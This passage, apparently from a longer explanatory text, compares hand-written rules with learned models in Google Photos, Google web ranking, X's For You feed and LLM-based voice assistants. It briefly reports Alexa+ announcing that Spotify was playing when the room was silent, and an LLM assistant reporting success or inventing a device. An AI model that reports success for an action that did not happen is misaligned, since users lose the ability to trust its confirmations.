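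The block meant that someone back from a gorilla reserve could not find their photos by searching for the animal. Mitchell supported removing the label "at least for a while", arguing that few people need to find gorillas and that a wrong label does serious harm. The decision was simple for Google because the missing category inconvenienced few customers, but it would be different for a wildlife charity.

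A narrower rule might have blocked fewer correct labels. Following Zunger's remark about photos of people, Google could have hidden the "gorilla" label only when a photo also contained a person. But this would have required a learned model to detect the person, and the app had trouble with dark-skinned faces, so the rule would have been most likely to fail for the people it was meant to protect. Blocking the word everywhere avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the model detects in a photo.

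A blocked label also produces no evidence that would justify restoring it. Google could compute the label without showing it, as Stripe lets merchants try out a fraud rule, but people would then have to check the hidden labels against users' private photos. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple could now tell apes from people but feared for their reputations. The newspaper's test of Google Lens, which searches the web from a photo, fits this view. Lens did not name a gorilla but showed other photos of gorillas as visual matches, so it could evidently recognise the animal.

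Blocking one word in one app also does not fix other products. Years later, according to a former Google employee, the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. Google fixed the problem before users had access to the camera.

### Ask Photos and classic search

Google's next photo search was much more general. In May 2024 it announced Ask Photos, which uses Gemini to answer questions about a photo library, and in September it opened the feature to selected users in the United States. *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024) gives the example "What did we eat at the hotel in Stanley?", which no list of labels could answer.

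Gemini first turns the question into a search plan, which can combine places, people and dates with looser ideas such as "themed birthday party". It then examines the photos it finds, reads any useful text in them, writes an answer and picks photos to show. For the hotel question, it might look for food pictures taken in Stanley and read the name of a dish on a menu. Each step can introduce an error. The search may miss the photo of the dinner, or it may return a meal from another restaurant in town and lead Gemini to name the wrong dish. A user can usually spot a wrong picture in a page of results, but a confidently worded answer about last year's dinner is harder to check.

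Ask Photos was also slow. On 3 June 2025 Aspinall, a product manager for Google Photos, announced that Google had paused the rollout because of problems with speed, quality and ease of use. Aspinall promised a new version with the "speed and recall of the original search", according to Engadget's *Google has 'paused' the Ask Photos rollout*. Recall matters because someone who types "dogs" usually wants all the dog photos at once.

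Google relaunched the feature later that month. The app showed results from its older search immediately, while Gemini kept working on harder questions in the background. A reviewer at Android Authority was "seriously impressed" after a day with the new version and wondered why Google had not released it first.

Other users kept complaining about irrelevant results and missing keyword matches, and one said they could no longer find photos by the text in them. Android Authority's *If Google Photos search feels worse lately, try this simple fix* (2026) says that turning Ask Photos off made search faster and more reliable for many people. Complaints on Reddit don't give an error rate for a service with more than 1.5 billion monthly users, and satisfied users seldom post, but Google did change the app in response.

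On 9 March 2026 Shimrit Ben-Yair, the head of Google Photos, announced a switch that lets users choose between Ask Photos and "fast classic search", according to Android Authority's *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use* (2026). Google had also improved some popular searches, and Ben-Yair gave "turtles", "purple dress" and "lipstick" as examples, according to Thurrott's *Google Photos now lets users disable Ask Photos search experience*.

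Classic search is also a learned system. Google Photos had used learned models to label pictures since its launch, and in September 2024 Google upgraded the ordinary search to accept descriptions such as "Kayaking on a lake surrounded by mountains". Users who switched back therefore gave up some generality for speed and more familiar results, but they did not return to hand-written rules. They could not read the weights of either system, but they had a fair idea from experience of what classic search would do with "beach".

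The switch gives users only partial control over which system answers. Mangalam (2026), in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*, explains that Google still chooses the view it considers best for each query. Classic search can stay selected through several simple searches, but a complicated question may move the app to Ask Photos, where it stays until the user changes it. A person could search for "beach" in classic mode, ask what they ate in Barcelona, then search for "beach" again and get results from Ask Photos.

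Word blocks have also reappeared. In August 2026 a user reported that searches for "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing in either mode, while "hemp" returned the expected pictures of cannabis. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) suggests that Gemini's safety filters may treat a search like a request to a chatbot, though that would not explain why classic search failed too. Blocking a word is less effective when a search can match meanings, because another word can find the same photos.

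Google may soon let Ask Photos act on what it finds. *Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a test of unreleased code in the app, in which Ask Photos found photos, enhanced them and put them in a new album from one request. If such a system misunderstands a request, the user may have to find and undo changes as well as ignore a few wrong pictures. In the version tested, Ask Photos showed each step and saved nothing until the user confirmed.

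## Web search: why Google kept hand-crafted signals

Google put a deep-learning model into its photo search within a year of the 2012 ImageNet contest, but it changed web search much more slowly. Web search finds pages that might match a search and then orders them using *signals*, which are features of a search or a page, such as how many other pages link to the page. In 2008 Google combined about 200 signals using a formula that its engineers had tuned by hand.

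That year Norvig told the blogger Anand Rajaraman that Google had also trained a model to do the ranking. *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) quotes Rajaraman's account. The best learned model was as good as the formula, and sometimes better, on Google's own measures of quality, but Google did not use it. Norvig suggested that one reason was hubris, because the experts who had created the formula believed they could beat a learned model. The other was a fear that a learned model might make "catastrophic errors" on searches very different from its training data, which the search team thought the formula was less likely to make.

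Average quality scores could not settle that second point, because a learned model can beat the formula on average and still return nonsense for one search in 1,000. The formula might also have failed on those searches, and Norvig reported only what the team believed. KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008) asked how anyone could trust a learned model to fly an aircraft if Google would not trust one to rank web pages.

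### Singhal's objections

Amit Singhal joined Google in 2000, rewrote the founders' original ranking algorithm and later led search. In 2015 he approved RankBrain, the first deep-learning system in Google's web search. But he hesitated to use machine learning more widely because it could be unpredictable and people could not see how it worked, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going*. Chris Nicholson, the founder of a deep-learning company, said engineers would have to adjust a learned system by "intuition, trial, and error".

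Singhal left in February 2016, and Google replaced him with John Giannandrea, its head of machine learning. Fortune's *Google's Search Guru to Step Down* (2016) described the appointment as a sign of Google's growing emphasis on AI. MarTech's *What’s Next, As Google’s Head Of Search Leaves* predicted a gradual change, which seems to have been right. Later in 2016, Gary Illyes of Google described using machine learning to combine two existing signals into a new one, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2016). But the objection that machine learning was too hard to debug remained after Singhal left. In March 2017, Illyes gave it as his reason for not expecting machine learning to take over most of the ranking (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017)).

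### RankBrain and the 70% test

About 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new to it. The team had worried about such unfamiliar searches in 2008, yet Google used its first deep-learning system largely to handle them. Simple matching had trouble with them too. Google's *How AI powers great search results* explains that in the early days, someone who typed "pziza" found only pages with the same misspelling. Engineers later wrote code for common typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key, but they could not list every way people might describe something.

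RankBrain represents words and phrases as embeddings, so it can relate an unfamiliar phrase to a familiar one with a similar meaning. Google's usual example is the search "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain?" A system that only matched words might return pages about shoppers. RankBrain has learned from how these words occur together on web pages that the question is probably about animals, so Google can return pages about apex predators.

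*Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (Clark, 2015) reported that within months RankBrain had become the third most important of Google's hundreds of signals. Greg Corrado, a Google scientist, was surprised by how well it worked. MarTech was more sceptical because Google had published only two or three examples. In these, RankBrain seemed mainly to turn an odd search into a more common one, such as "top level of the food chain", and did not obviously judge which pages were best. Google says RankBrain also helps rank the top results.

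Google also tested RankBrain against its own search engineers by having both guess which page in a set Google's search engine would rank first. The engineers were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain was right 80% of the time. The test measured how well they predicted Google's ranking, which does not always put the best page first, so it does not support the Christian Science Monitor's conclusion that RankBrain ranked pages better than people did. Clark does not say how many pages were in each set, so we can't tell how far the scores were above chance, which would be 50% with two pages and 10% with ten.

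The engineers' score is more interesting as evidence about predictability, because they wrote the mostly hand-crafted ranking software and still misjudged its first choice three times in ten. They were judging by eye, and could have calculated the answer if they had been given every signal's value. Evidently, being able to read a formula with hundreds of signals is not enough to predict its results at a glance. In this test, a learned model predicted them better than the engineers who maintained the formula.

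### DeepRank and RankEmbed

Google added more deep learning over the next few years. In 2018 it introduced neural matching, which compares the ideas in a whole search with those in a whole page. In 2019 it added BERT, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it. Before BERT, the search "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" mostly returned pages about filling prescriptions, because Google's systems gave too little weight to "for someone". With BERT, Google can recognize that the person wants to collect medicine for somebody else. DeepRank is a ranking signal based on BERT.

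Running a large network on every page that matches a search would take too long. In court testimony quoted by Search Engine Land, Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, explained that Google therefore first uses a set of signals to cut tens of thousands of pages to several hundred, and only then applies further ranking that includes machine learning. A learned model used only at that later stage can still rank the wrong page first, but only a page that the earlier signals selected.

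RankEmbed can help find pages as well as rank them. It turns the search and each page into embeddings and takes their dot product, the same calculation that matches a description to a photo, so it can find a page that shares no words with the search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that RankEmbed was trained on a hundredth of the data used for earlier ranking models but gave better results.

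Nayak has given different accounts of how well RankEmbed handles rare searches. In 2023 he testified that a later version, RankEmbedBERT, "particularly helped with long-tail queries", meaning rare searches. But in January 2025 he said that RankEmbed was very fast and gave high quality on common searches but could perform poorly on rare ones, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Both statements could be true. As one signal among many, RankEmbed may find good pages for rare searches that the other signals miss, but by itself it might confuse two similar part numbers that ordinary word matching would tell apart. It could also improve results for rare searches on average but fail very badly on some, which was the team's worry in 2008.

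### What "hand-crafted" means

In February 2025 HJ Kim, an engineer who had worked on many of Google's signals, said that almost all of them except RankBrain and DeepRank were hand-crafted. Google kept them that way so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). By contrast, the social network X has since removed the hand-engineered features from its feed.

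Kim used "hand-crafted" loosely. Engineers look at data, choose a type of curve (often an S-shaped one called a sigmoid) and work out where its threshold should be, rather than picking every number by hand. The signal that Kim called "clicks", for instance, historically measured how long people stayed on a page before returning to the search results. As a made-up example, an engineer might turn a stay of *t* seconds into a score with the formula 32/(1 + e^(−(t − 30)/10)). A stay of 10 seconds scores 3.8, 30 seconds scores 16 and 50 seconds scores 28.2. After that the curve flattens, so staying for two minutes instead of one adds only 1.5.

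In the extreme case, Kim said, an engineer picks the midpoint, here 30 seconds, by eye. For most signals, Google runs a regression, which finds the numbers that best fit data such as page content, clicks and human raters' judgments. Most hand-crafted signals are therefore partly learned, and resemble the shop's complaint model more than its three written rules. But a curve like this has only a few numbers, and an engineer can plot it and move its midpoint to 40 seconds without retraining a large network.

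Google then combines the signals in layers. Kim named three basic ones: anchors (links from other pages), body (the words on the page) and clicks. Together they form most of a page's relevance score for a search. Nayak said Google calculates its top-level signals as weighted sums of the logarithms of raw signals.

Suppose someone searches for "mend bicycle puncture". A repair guide has 8 links from other pages, and visitors stay for 30 seconds. A bicycle shop's page has 512 links, and visitors stay for 19 seconds. The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach it from 1, so 8 has a logarithm of 3. With made-up weights, the scores are:

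| Signal | Weight | Guide's value | Guide's points | Shop's value | Shop's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1 | 8 | 3 | 512 | 9 |
| Body | 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Clicks | 1 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | | | 15 | | 16 |

The shop ranks first even though its page is less useful. The score already uses logarithms to limit the effect of links, so having 64 times as many earns the shop only 6 extra points. An engineer can compare how much each signal adds to the score, as with the word weights in naive Bayes.

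### Tracing a bad result

Google's engineers have a tool for such comparisons. Nayak demonstrated it by searching for "james allan umass". A debugging window first showed how Google had interpreted the search, for example by expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts" and considering "Allen" as another spelling of "allan". It then listed the ten results, with each result's total score and its score on every top-level signal. An engineer can select any two results and see where their scores differ.

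For the puncture search, the engineer would see that the guide leads the shop by 4 points on body and 1 on clicks but trails by 6 on anchors. The engineer would then look at the shop's links. Suppose 480 of the 512 come from other sites with the same owner. If Google stops counting such links, the shop has 32 left, worth 5 points, and its total falls to 12, which puts the guide first.

The engineer can also predict some effects of a change on searches that nobody has checked. Nayak said that Google designs its signals to be *monotonic*, meaning that raising a signal always pushes a page's ranking in the same direction. If more links can only help a page, ignoring some links cannot raise any page's score. The change may still hurt a university whose departments have good reason to link to one another, so the engineer has to test it. This constraint may help explain the team's confidence in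 2008, because even on an unusual search the formula favours pages with more links and better matching words. An ordinary deep network has no built-in guarantee of this kind.

Some faults are harder to see in a table of scores, such as the bias in an early Google signal that compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it. Nayak explained that the signal favoured links already near the top, because people tend to click those first. Suppose the first result for "currency conversion" gets 40 clicks and the second gets 20, and people are normally twice as likely to click whatever comes first. The two pages are then equally good, but the signal rates the first twice as highly and keeps it on top. A Google engineer developed a version that took position into account. People can also manipulate clicks, which is one reason Google avoids ranking pages simply by predicting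 what users will click.

Hand-crafted signals also did not prevent embarrassing results. Nayak recalled reports that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier. Google changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first. Varied results may be useful for a search like "Michael Jordan", a name several people share, but not when one side of an apparent disagreement is false. Nobody had foreseen the Holocaust result from the formula, though Kim said that being able to adjust how signals treat unusual cases had helped Google respond to public criticism.

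Signals that engineers can understand may also be easier for publishers to exploit. When links and matching words brought visitors, *content farms* produced thousands of articles to attract them. According to Kim, they paid students 50 cents an article. Kim started a page quality team around 2008, when these farms had become a serious problem. The team's quality score, like Graham's spam filter, is safer if outsiders do not know the details. Kim thought competitors could work out many of Google's curves if they had enough of its search data.

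Google has also tried to make its deep-learning signals easier to trace. Nayak said that engineers could break DeepRank down into parts resembling traditional signals, and that combining these with the traditional signals improved results. Kim described a related system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to make signals from language models more transparent, but knew little about its details. Breaking DeepRank into parts can help an engineer find which one raised a bad page's ranking, but it is still difficult to find out why the network gave that part a high value.

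### Evidence from Google's defence

The accounts by Kim and Nayak are unusually detailed, but both men were helping Google defend itself in court. In August 2024 a federal judge had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the US government wanted the company to share data and ranking signals with competitors. Kim and Nayak were speaking to James Allan, Google's expert witness, with Google's lawyers and consultants on the calls. The documents are partly redacted notes of these calls, and neither man was under oath.

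Google benefited from presenting its signals as the work of its engineers. If its advantage came mainly from the searches that its unlawful contracts had brought in, the court had more reason to make it share what it had gained from them. Kim's remarks about how much work the signals had taken fit Google's argument closely. In September 2025 the court refused to make Google share higher-level signals that were "primarily the product of engineering and innovation", but ordered it to share user data behind RankEmbed, though not the model itself.

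Nayak's admission about RankEmbed's weakness on rare searches is also more credible because it went against Google's interests. Google was arguing that competitors could use its data to train a model that imitated its ranking, and it used RankEmbed as an example of how well such a model could work.

The debugging argument was made long before the case began in 2020. Norvig described the team's distrust of learned ranking in 2008, and Illyes gave the difficulty of debugging as a reason in 2017. Kim's claim that almost every signal is hand-crafted is less informative than it sounds, because some signals matter more than others. RankBrain was one of hundreds of signals in 2015 but ranked third in importance, and Google says that BERT plays a critical role in almost every search in English. Kim's list of exceptions also leaves out RankEmbed, which Nayak called one of Google's main signals trained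 with language models.

Kim also said that Google's approach gave it a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose more complex learned systems were hard to fix. Dandekar, who had worked on Bing, argues instead in *Do Search Engine Algorithms Get More Complicated Over Time* that small improvements make a ranking system steadily more complicated until engineers replace its hand-made heuristics with machine learning. Zinkevich gave Google's own engineers similar advice. Both Kim and Dandekar may be right, because Kim was comparing how easily an engineer can repair one signal, while Dandekar was describing how complicated the whole system becomes. Neither gives figures on how long repairs take at each company.

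### Language models in Google Search

Since 2024 Google has also used LLMs to write answers to some searches. In a feature called AI Overviews, an LLM summarizes the search results, and the summary appears above the links. Liz Reid, the head of search, testified that Google shows a summary only when it expects the information to be good and a useful addition to the page. AI Mode, added in 2025, is for longer questions and follow-ups. Reid told Semafor, in *Google’s head of search on the company’s AI transition*, that Google offers several options because not everyone is ready for the same thing at the same time.

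*Grounding* means giving an LLM search results to work from. It reduces made-up answers and lets the model use information newer than its training data, but it doesn't eliminate errors. It also makes ranking more important, since the LLM may repeat whatever is on the chosen pages. An engineer investigating a false answer must check whether the ranking supplied a bad page or the LLM misinterpreted a good one. The debugging window can help find a ranking problem, but it can't show why the LLM produced a particular answer.

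Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, a system that relies on RankEmbed signals. It is faster than ordinary search but retrieves fewer pages and, according to the court's findings, gives lower-quality results. If RankEmbed is weak on rare searches, FastSearch may do worst on obscure subjects. LLMs also have the least information about those subjects, so they would be least able to detect errors in the pages it retrieves.

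Reid testified that searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since AI Overviews began, and that people who used them were more satisfied. This suggests that people like the feature, but they may not notice when a fluent summary is wrong. eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It* quotes Google's warning that AI Mode "won't always get it right". When Google is not confident in an AI answer, it may show ordinary search results instead. Mistakes can also have legal consequences. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible, in a preliminary ruling, for allegedly defamatory statements in AI Overviews.

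In May 2026 Google changed its search box for the first time in about 25 years. GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) reported that people can now type longer questions and add pictures, videos and files. TIME (2026) described suggestions that go beyond completing the user's words. But Reid has said that lists of links are not going away, according to Tech Brew's *Google exec says link lists aren’t going away as search transforms*.

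Google may also replace more of the system that ranks those links. In January 2025 Nayak said that the company was rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with LLMs playing a larger part in finding, ranking and displaying results, but he did not say that it had decided to drop its hand-crafted signals. He mentioned how long LLMs take to run as one consideration, which matters more for sorting thousands of pages before the user sees anything than for writing an answer.

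## Social media feeds: X removes its hand-engineered features

Google's search engineers kept most of their signals hand-crafted so that they could repair them. X (formerly Twitter) instead removed the hand-engineered features from its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from accounts they don't. X published much of the feed's code both before and after the change, so the feed is a good test of how much people can predict about a system from reading its code.

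### The feed in 2023

Twitter first released its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Its guide to the code, *X's Recommendation Algorithm*, lists more than two dozen components. One sorted users into communities, another estimated how likely two users were to interact, and a third rated each account's reputation with PageRank, the method Google's founders invented to rank web pages by their links.

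A learned model already did the main ranking. Twitter's engineering blog describes a neural network with about 48 million weights, which scored about 1,500 posts at a time using thousands of features that people had chosen. Examples from TensorFlow (2019) include how recent a post was, whether it contained a picture or video, and how many interactions it had received.

For each post, the network estimated the probability that the user would take each of ten actions, such as liking it or replying to it. Twitter multiplied each probability by a weight that its staff had set, then added up the results. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that Twitter stored these weights outside the code because it changed them often, and had to publish them separately. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation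 Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

### How the new system builds a feed

X published the code for a new feed system in January 2026 and updated it in May. The guide to this code, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes a model called Phoenix, which predicts what a user will do with a post based on what the user has liked, replied to and shared before. Phoenix is a *transformer*, a type of deep-learning model built around attention, a mechanism that Google Translate's neural system also used. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adapted the design from its language model Grok.

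The system first collects candidate posts for the feed. It gets recent posts by accounts the user follows from a store called Thunder. To find posts by other accounts, Phoenix turns the user's history into one embedding and each post into another, and compares them by dot product, as Google's RankEmbed does with a search and a web page. This produces a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code that X published in August 2026. Hand-written filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted.

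Phoenix next estimates the probability of each action for every remaining post. It can use the user's history but not the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch, and X can reuse it. X stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so a user who refreshes the feed within that time may get much the same posts again.

The system then combines the probabilities into one score:

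score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + …

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while reports, blocks and mutes have negative ones. X withheld the new system's weights until 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The example below uses four of the real weights, as listed by Foreground Digital (2026) in *X published the real rules of reach*, and invented probabilities for one user and two posts from accounts the user follows.

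| Action | Weight | Cake recipe: probability | Points | Political argument: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.4% | 0.080 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.157 | | 0.203 |

The argument ranks first because this user is quite likely to reply to it. A small change in one prediction could reverse the order. If Phoenix put the probability of a report at 0.08% instead of 0.05%, the argument's score would fall to 0.133. Changing one weight could also reverse the order. If the reply weight were 3 (an invented figure), the recipe would score 0.137 and the argument 0.103.

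X then adjusts the scores. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, which would reduce the argument's score to 0.152, just below the recipe's. To limit repeated authors, it also multiplies each post's score by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^*k*, where *k* is the number of higher-ranked posts by the same author. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. The system selects 50 posts, removes any that X's visibility rules exclude, such as spam, and shows 35.

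### What people still set by hand

According to xAI's guide, X has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". The claim about features is roughly true of how Phoenix judges relevance. Phoenix learns what appeals to a user from their past actions, so engineers no longer have to guess which properties of a post matter. The guide's narrower version of the claim, "No manual feature engineering for content relevance", is easier to defend.

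The wider system still collects measurements that people defined. The May update added counts of likes and other engagement, language codes and a score for mutual follows. Machine Learning At Scale identifies the mutual-follow score as a Jaccard score, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined. Two accounts with 20 followers in common and 100 distinct followers in total would score 0.2. This is a hand-engineered feature in the ordinary sense, though it is unclear from the guide whether Phoenix uses it or only the filters and later adjustments do.

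The claim about "most heuristics" is more doubtful. The guide itself names twelve filters. People also choose which actions count, and the list grew from 22 weighted actions in May to about 60 in August. The August code contains many other settings:

| What people set | Setting in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weights on actions | From −234 for a report to 20 for copying a link |
| Original posts from people who follow the user back | Reply weight rises from 5 to 20 |
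| Posts by strangers | Score multiplied by 0.75 |
| Repeated posts by one author | Second post keeps 62.5% of its score, with a floor of 25% |
| Little-seen posts by authors with under 1,000 followers | One may move up to about 15th or 16th place |
| Videos under 10 seconds | No points for a video view |
| Balance between high scores and variety | 0.65, where 1 would favour scores alone |

The earlier releases may also have looked simpler because they left out parts of the system. helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, compared the 2023 code to a city that different teams had built over a decade, and the May code to one transformer with "a handful of pipes around it". The 2023 services were written largely in Scala, and the May code entirely in Rust and Python. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, about 24% of the published code was in Scala again by August. X had probably kept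 some older components running all along.

### What an outsider can predict

Anyone who reads the August code can predict some of the feed's behaviour with confidence. For example, a blocked account's posts will not appear, and if an author publishes eight posts in a row, the code will lower the scores of most of them. But a reader can't calculate the model's probabilities for a real user without the trained production model and that user's history, and X has released neither.

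| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on actions | Yes, separately from the code | No | No | Yes |
| Trained ranking model | No | No | Small version only | Production version still withheld |
| Training data | No | No | None listed | None listed |

Narayanan wrote that Twitter could not release its trained models or data in 2023 without violating users' privacy. A programmer who had searched that year's release for trained models told Fortune reporter Robison (2023) that without them it was "all hat and no cattle". The small version of Phoenix released in May has only two layers. People can run it to see how the steps fit together, but its predictions may differ from those of the production model.

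After X released the code in January, users tried to extract advice from it, and popular posts recommended video, conversation or sticking to one subject. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), "They can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released."

People misread the August weights by dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes. The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular user will act, not the number of people who have already done so. In the worked example, the risk of a report lowered the argument's score by only 0.117 points. A researcher quoted by Engadget made a similar mistake about the old system, describing its score as a calculation from actual likes and replies. Twitter's blog shows that the 2023 score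 also used predicted probabilities. The important change was in the inputs the model used to predict them.

Thickstun also argued that as more decisions move into neural networks, even X's own engineers understand less about how the system makes them. Publishing the production model would let researchers run it on many sample histories and measure which kinds of post it favours, but it would not explain how the model makes its decisions.

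An author who knew a post's exact score still could not predict how many people would see it. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience, because users respond to what the feed shows them and those responses affect later rankings.

Published weights also go out of date. Engadget reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets in 2023. The figure was 13.5 in that year's updated list and 5 by August 2026. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since a different model now supplies the probabilities, but someone who had planned their posts around the first one would have been using the wrong number.

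Separate visibility rules determine whether a post can appear at all, and they are stricter for posts by strangers. Following an author removes 26 of the checks. X accepts more false positives from its spam detectors when it is recommending a stranger's post than when the user has asked to see the author. X published many of the rules in August, but *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the release, notes that X blanked out several of the cut-offs, so a reader can know that a check exists without knowing whether a given post would pass it.

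Since August, X has let people who have published at least ten posts in the past month use a page called "Under the Hood" to see how the ranking system has affected their posts and account. The page shows labels that might limit a post's visibility, according to an explanation from X quoted by Social Media Today. Like Google's tools for mass emailers, it helps people diagnose a problem after it has occurred.

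All of this assumes that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to let outside reviewers check that it does, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Effects on users and demands from regulators

xAI's guide names simpler data pipelines as a benefit of removing hand-engineered features. It gives no figures on whether users liked the new feed better or saw different kinds of posts.

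The best outside evidence is an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, described in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), in which turning on the For You feed shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. The effect persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. Because the study compared For You with a chronological feed, it can't show what replacing the old ranking system did. Nature published it only a month after X released the new code, so the experiment almost certainly took place before the release.

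In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* reported a study finding that the algorithm misinterprets outrage. One possible reason is that the scoring formula gives angry and friendly replies the same weight, so a post that makes someone furious can rank higher because they are likely to reply.

European regulators can demand material that X does not publish. Tech Labari, a site that runs some AI-generated stories, reports in *What You Need To Know About X's New Algorithm* that the EU has ordered X to preserve data about its algorithm through 2026. In 2023, Narayanan expressed some hope that the auditing requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act would help outsiders understand how feeds affect people.

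X added a written filter for Brazil's 2026 elections because of the country's electoral law. The filter removes certain posts from recommendations but treats posts by followed authors differently. X's engineers quoted the relevant statute in a comment above the code, so a lawyer can compare the rule with the law without running Phoenix.

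## Voice assistants and customer-service agents: when an LLM takes the commands

A voice assistant controls devices in the home, so its mistakes can leave a light on or an alarm unset, whereas a bad prediction in X's feed puts an unwanted post on somebody's screen. Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and Google built a rival, Google Assistant. In 2025 both firms began replacing them with assistants that use LLMs. Amazon started rolling out Alexa+ in March, and Google opened early access to Gemini for Home in the United States on 28 October, according to Automated Home. The new assistants could follow requests that the old ones rejected, but many users found them worse at simple jobs.

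### "Turn off the kitchen light"

The old Alexa combined small learned models with thousands of hand-written rules, according to *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024). Assistants of this kind work with *intents* and *slots*. An intent is one of a fixed list of actions that developers have prepared the software to perform, such as switching something off. A slot is a blank in the intent for a detail such as the device's name.

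When someone says "turn off the kitchen light", a learned speech recogniser turns the sound into text. The software matches the text to the switch-off intent and fills the intent's device slot with "kitchen light". It then looks for a device of that name in the household's list and sends the command that a programmer wrote for this intent. The same text and device list always produce the same command.

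Older voice assistants apologize when someone says "it's too bright in here" unless a developer has prepared for that phrase. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, calls them "template matchers" in Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), a repost of an article by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge. After "play radio", for example, they look for the name of a station. To use another company's service, people had to say "Alexa, ask" followed by the service's name and a request. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) calls this pattern unnatural.

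People adapted to the old assistant, and a former Amazon scientist told Goldman that customers were "talking in Alexa language". These habits made the assistant easier to predict but left Amazon with few recordings of ordinary conversation for training an LLM, so its staff had to generate artificial dialogues.

In the new design, an LLM takes over the middle of the process, working out what the user wants and writing a call to an *API* (application programming interface), the set of commands that one piece of software accepts from another. ZenML's *Transforming a voice assistant from scripted commands to generative AI conversation* summarises the Alexa team's description of the steps. The LLM first picks an "expert", Amazon's term for the software that handles one area, such as reminders. Then it chooses one of that expert's APIs and fills in the details. For the kitchen light, it might write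 something like `set_power("kitchen light", "off")`.

The team considers choosing the expert the hardest and most critical step, because the assistant can rarely recover from a wrong choice. If a user says "let me know when Daisy doesn't get fed by noon", the experts for notifications, reminders and calendars all look plausible.

| Step | How the older assistant can fail | How the LLM assistant can fail |
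|---|---|---|
| Hearing the words | It hears "chicken light" | It hears "chicken light" |
| Working out the request | The wording matches no intent, or the wrong one | The LLM picks the wrong expert or action |
| Finding the device | The household gave the light another name | The LLM picks another light, or invents one |
| Sending the command | The light is offline | The light is offline, or the call contains a mistake |
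| Replying | A stock reply does not fit | The LLM reports success when nothing has happened |

Failures can be most confusing when the assistant reports success. *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* (Del Rey, 2025) describes Alexa+ announcing that Spotify was playing when the room was silent. When the old Alexa apologized, the user at least knew that the command had failed.

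### What reviewers found

Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) is a mostly favourable review based on several weeks of home use. The reviewer could say "the light over the sink" instead of having to say "kitchen sink light". When the reviewer remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. One sentence could switch on lights, set the thermostat and open the blinds, which used to take three commands. Alexa+ also handled a five-year-old's pauses and repeated words, which had regularly caused problems for the old version.

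Setting up routines also became much easier. The reviewer asked for the backyard lights to come on if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and Alexa+ wrote an if-then routine that would run later, whenever the camera detected motion between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The reviewer had not given any hours, so the LLM filled them in. Its choice was sensible, but anyone who goes to bed at midnight would want to check it.

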